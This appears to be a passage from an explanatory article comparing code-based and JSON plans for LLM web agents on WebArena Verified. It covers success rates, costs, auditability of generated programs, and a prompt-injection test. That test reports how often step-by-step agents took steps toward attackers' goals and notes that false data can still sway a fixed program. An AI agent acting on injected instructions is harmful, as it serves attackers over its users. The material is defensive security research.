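An earlier version of Baya also fixed its plan in advance, but wrote it in JSON. The plan listed the operations, their order and their arguments, with references to earlier results. A fixed engine interpreted it and supported a limited set of filters, loops and conditions. Chow and colleagues compared the two versions on 581 tasks from WebArena Verified, a corrected benchmark that uses self-hosted websites:

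| Site | Sonnet 4.6: JSON | Sonnet 4.6: code | Gemini 3.5 Flash: JSON | Gemini 3.5 Flash: code | GPT-5.6 Luna: JSON | GPT-5.6 Luna: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 83.1% | 92.9% | 70.8% | 85.1% | 65.6% | 72.1% |
| Online shop | 49.1% | 71.3% | 55.6% | 74.3% | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Shop administration | 53.3% | 81.3% | 48.0% | 70.7% | 39.3% | 78.7% |
| Discussion forum | 82.1% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 44.3% | 83.0% |
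| Average of the sites | 66.9% | 82.4% | 65.0% | 79.2% | 48.4% | 73.9% |

Code did better than JSON plans in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 14 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. Two of the three models gained very little on the forum. The largest gains for Sonnet and Gemini came on the two shop sites, where Chow and colleagues say tasks often involve nested requests, many pages of results, and filtering or ranking. The comparison suggests that a small planning language can be too restrictive even when it has loops and conditions, as the JSON plans did.

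However, the two versions differ in more than notation. The JSON system was an earlier design, so the code version may include other improvements. The code version also used 6.8 times as many tokens and took 327 seconds per task instead of 82. Some of its lead may come from that extra work, although the cost was about the same ($0.70 compared with $0.73).

Chow and colleagues also tested an agent that chose each action after seeing the last result. It had the same information about the websites' operations and could also use the browser. Averaged over the three models, it completed 66.7% of tasks and Baya completed 77.8%, but Baya cost twice as much and took nearly four times as long. On shop administration, the step-by-step agent scored 15 points higher than Baya with Gemini and 11 points higher with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some jobs are easier in the browser. For example, a person can reorder an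 item with one click, while a program has to find the old order, create a cart, add the item and supply the addresses.

#### What the fixed program guarantees

In a separate test, none of 84 prompt-injection attacks led Baya to take a step towards the attacker's goal. The step-by-step agents took such a step in 16.2% of cases on average when they could use the websites' programming interfaces, and in 25.5% with only a browser. Few of the attacks on these agents succeeded completely, and Sonnet with the programming interfaces also resisted every attack. Baya's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

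The protection limits which operations the program can perform, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is right. False data can still change a value or affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If someone enters a false amount in the expense system, a fixed travel program will include it in the total. Chow and colleagues exclude this kind of manipulation from their security goal.

Fixing the program in advance also rules out tasks in which the data supplies new instructions, such as carrying out whatever requests are in an email from the boss. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found no such tasks in WebArena, though 19% of the benchmark's tasks needed a model to interpret text, for instance to summarise reviews. A Baya program can call a model for that, but the model has no tools and can only return a value. Only 11 of the 627 programs the researchers examined made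 such a call.

Much of the checking shifts to the list of trusted operations, which the researchers built by hand. The forum's programming interface had only 16 operations, enough for a third of the forum's tasks, so the researchers wrote others that control a browser internally. Someone has to update those operations whenever the website changes. But they are ordinary software that lasts beyond a single run, so developers can review and test them in the usual ways.

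### Are programs easier to inspect?

Fu and colleagues argue in their survey that code suits agents because it is "executable, inspectable, and stateful". A runtime can carry out what the model wrote, the harness can read and store each step of the computation, and the program's state preserves progress between steps. Microsoft similarly calls a plan in one block of code compact and auditable. Chow and colleagues add that people can inspect a fixed program and check it against a policy before it runs.

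In the travel task, code is easier to check in some ways. A reviewer can read the whole program in a minute, whereas the structured version consists of 24 calls and at least a thousand expense lines. The comparison `spent > limits[level]` defines exactly what counts as overspending. With structured calls, the model may apply that rule without writing it down.

But a short program can still hide a mistake from a careful reader. Hugging Face's disk-filling example contains this line:

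```python
img.save('simple_image_{i}.png')
```

Python inserts the number `i` into the filename only if the letter `f` comes before the opening quotation mark. Without the `f`, every pass through the loop writes to the same file, and the program leaves one image on the disk instead of 10,000. The mistake is easy to overlook, perhaps because the intention is obvious from the code. A log of saved files would show the same name 10,000 times.

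Generated programs allow new kinds of failure and attack. Felendler and colleagues propose sandboxing, checking the code before it runs, and checking the result afterwards to deal with them. Being able to read a program helps, but someone still has to look for these problems.

None of the experiments described so far compared how many faults reviewers found when the same faulty runs were shown as programs and as call logs. Which format reveals more probably depends on the kind of fault. A wrong rule should be easier to find in the program, while an unexpected currency should be easier to find in the returned data. A team that keeps both the program and the returned data can check one against the other.

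A program for a recurring task can be kept after its first run. Chow and colleagues suggest caching programs for common workflows, mainly to avoid writing them again. If the manager asks about travel budgets every quarter, a developer could take the program from the first run, test it with a bill in yen and a timeout, and put the corrected version under version control. The agent could then call it as an ordinary tool.
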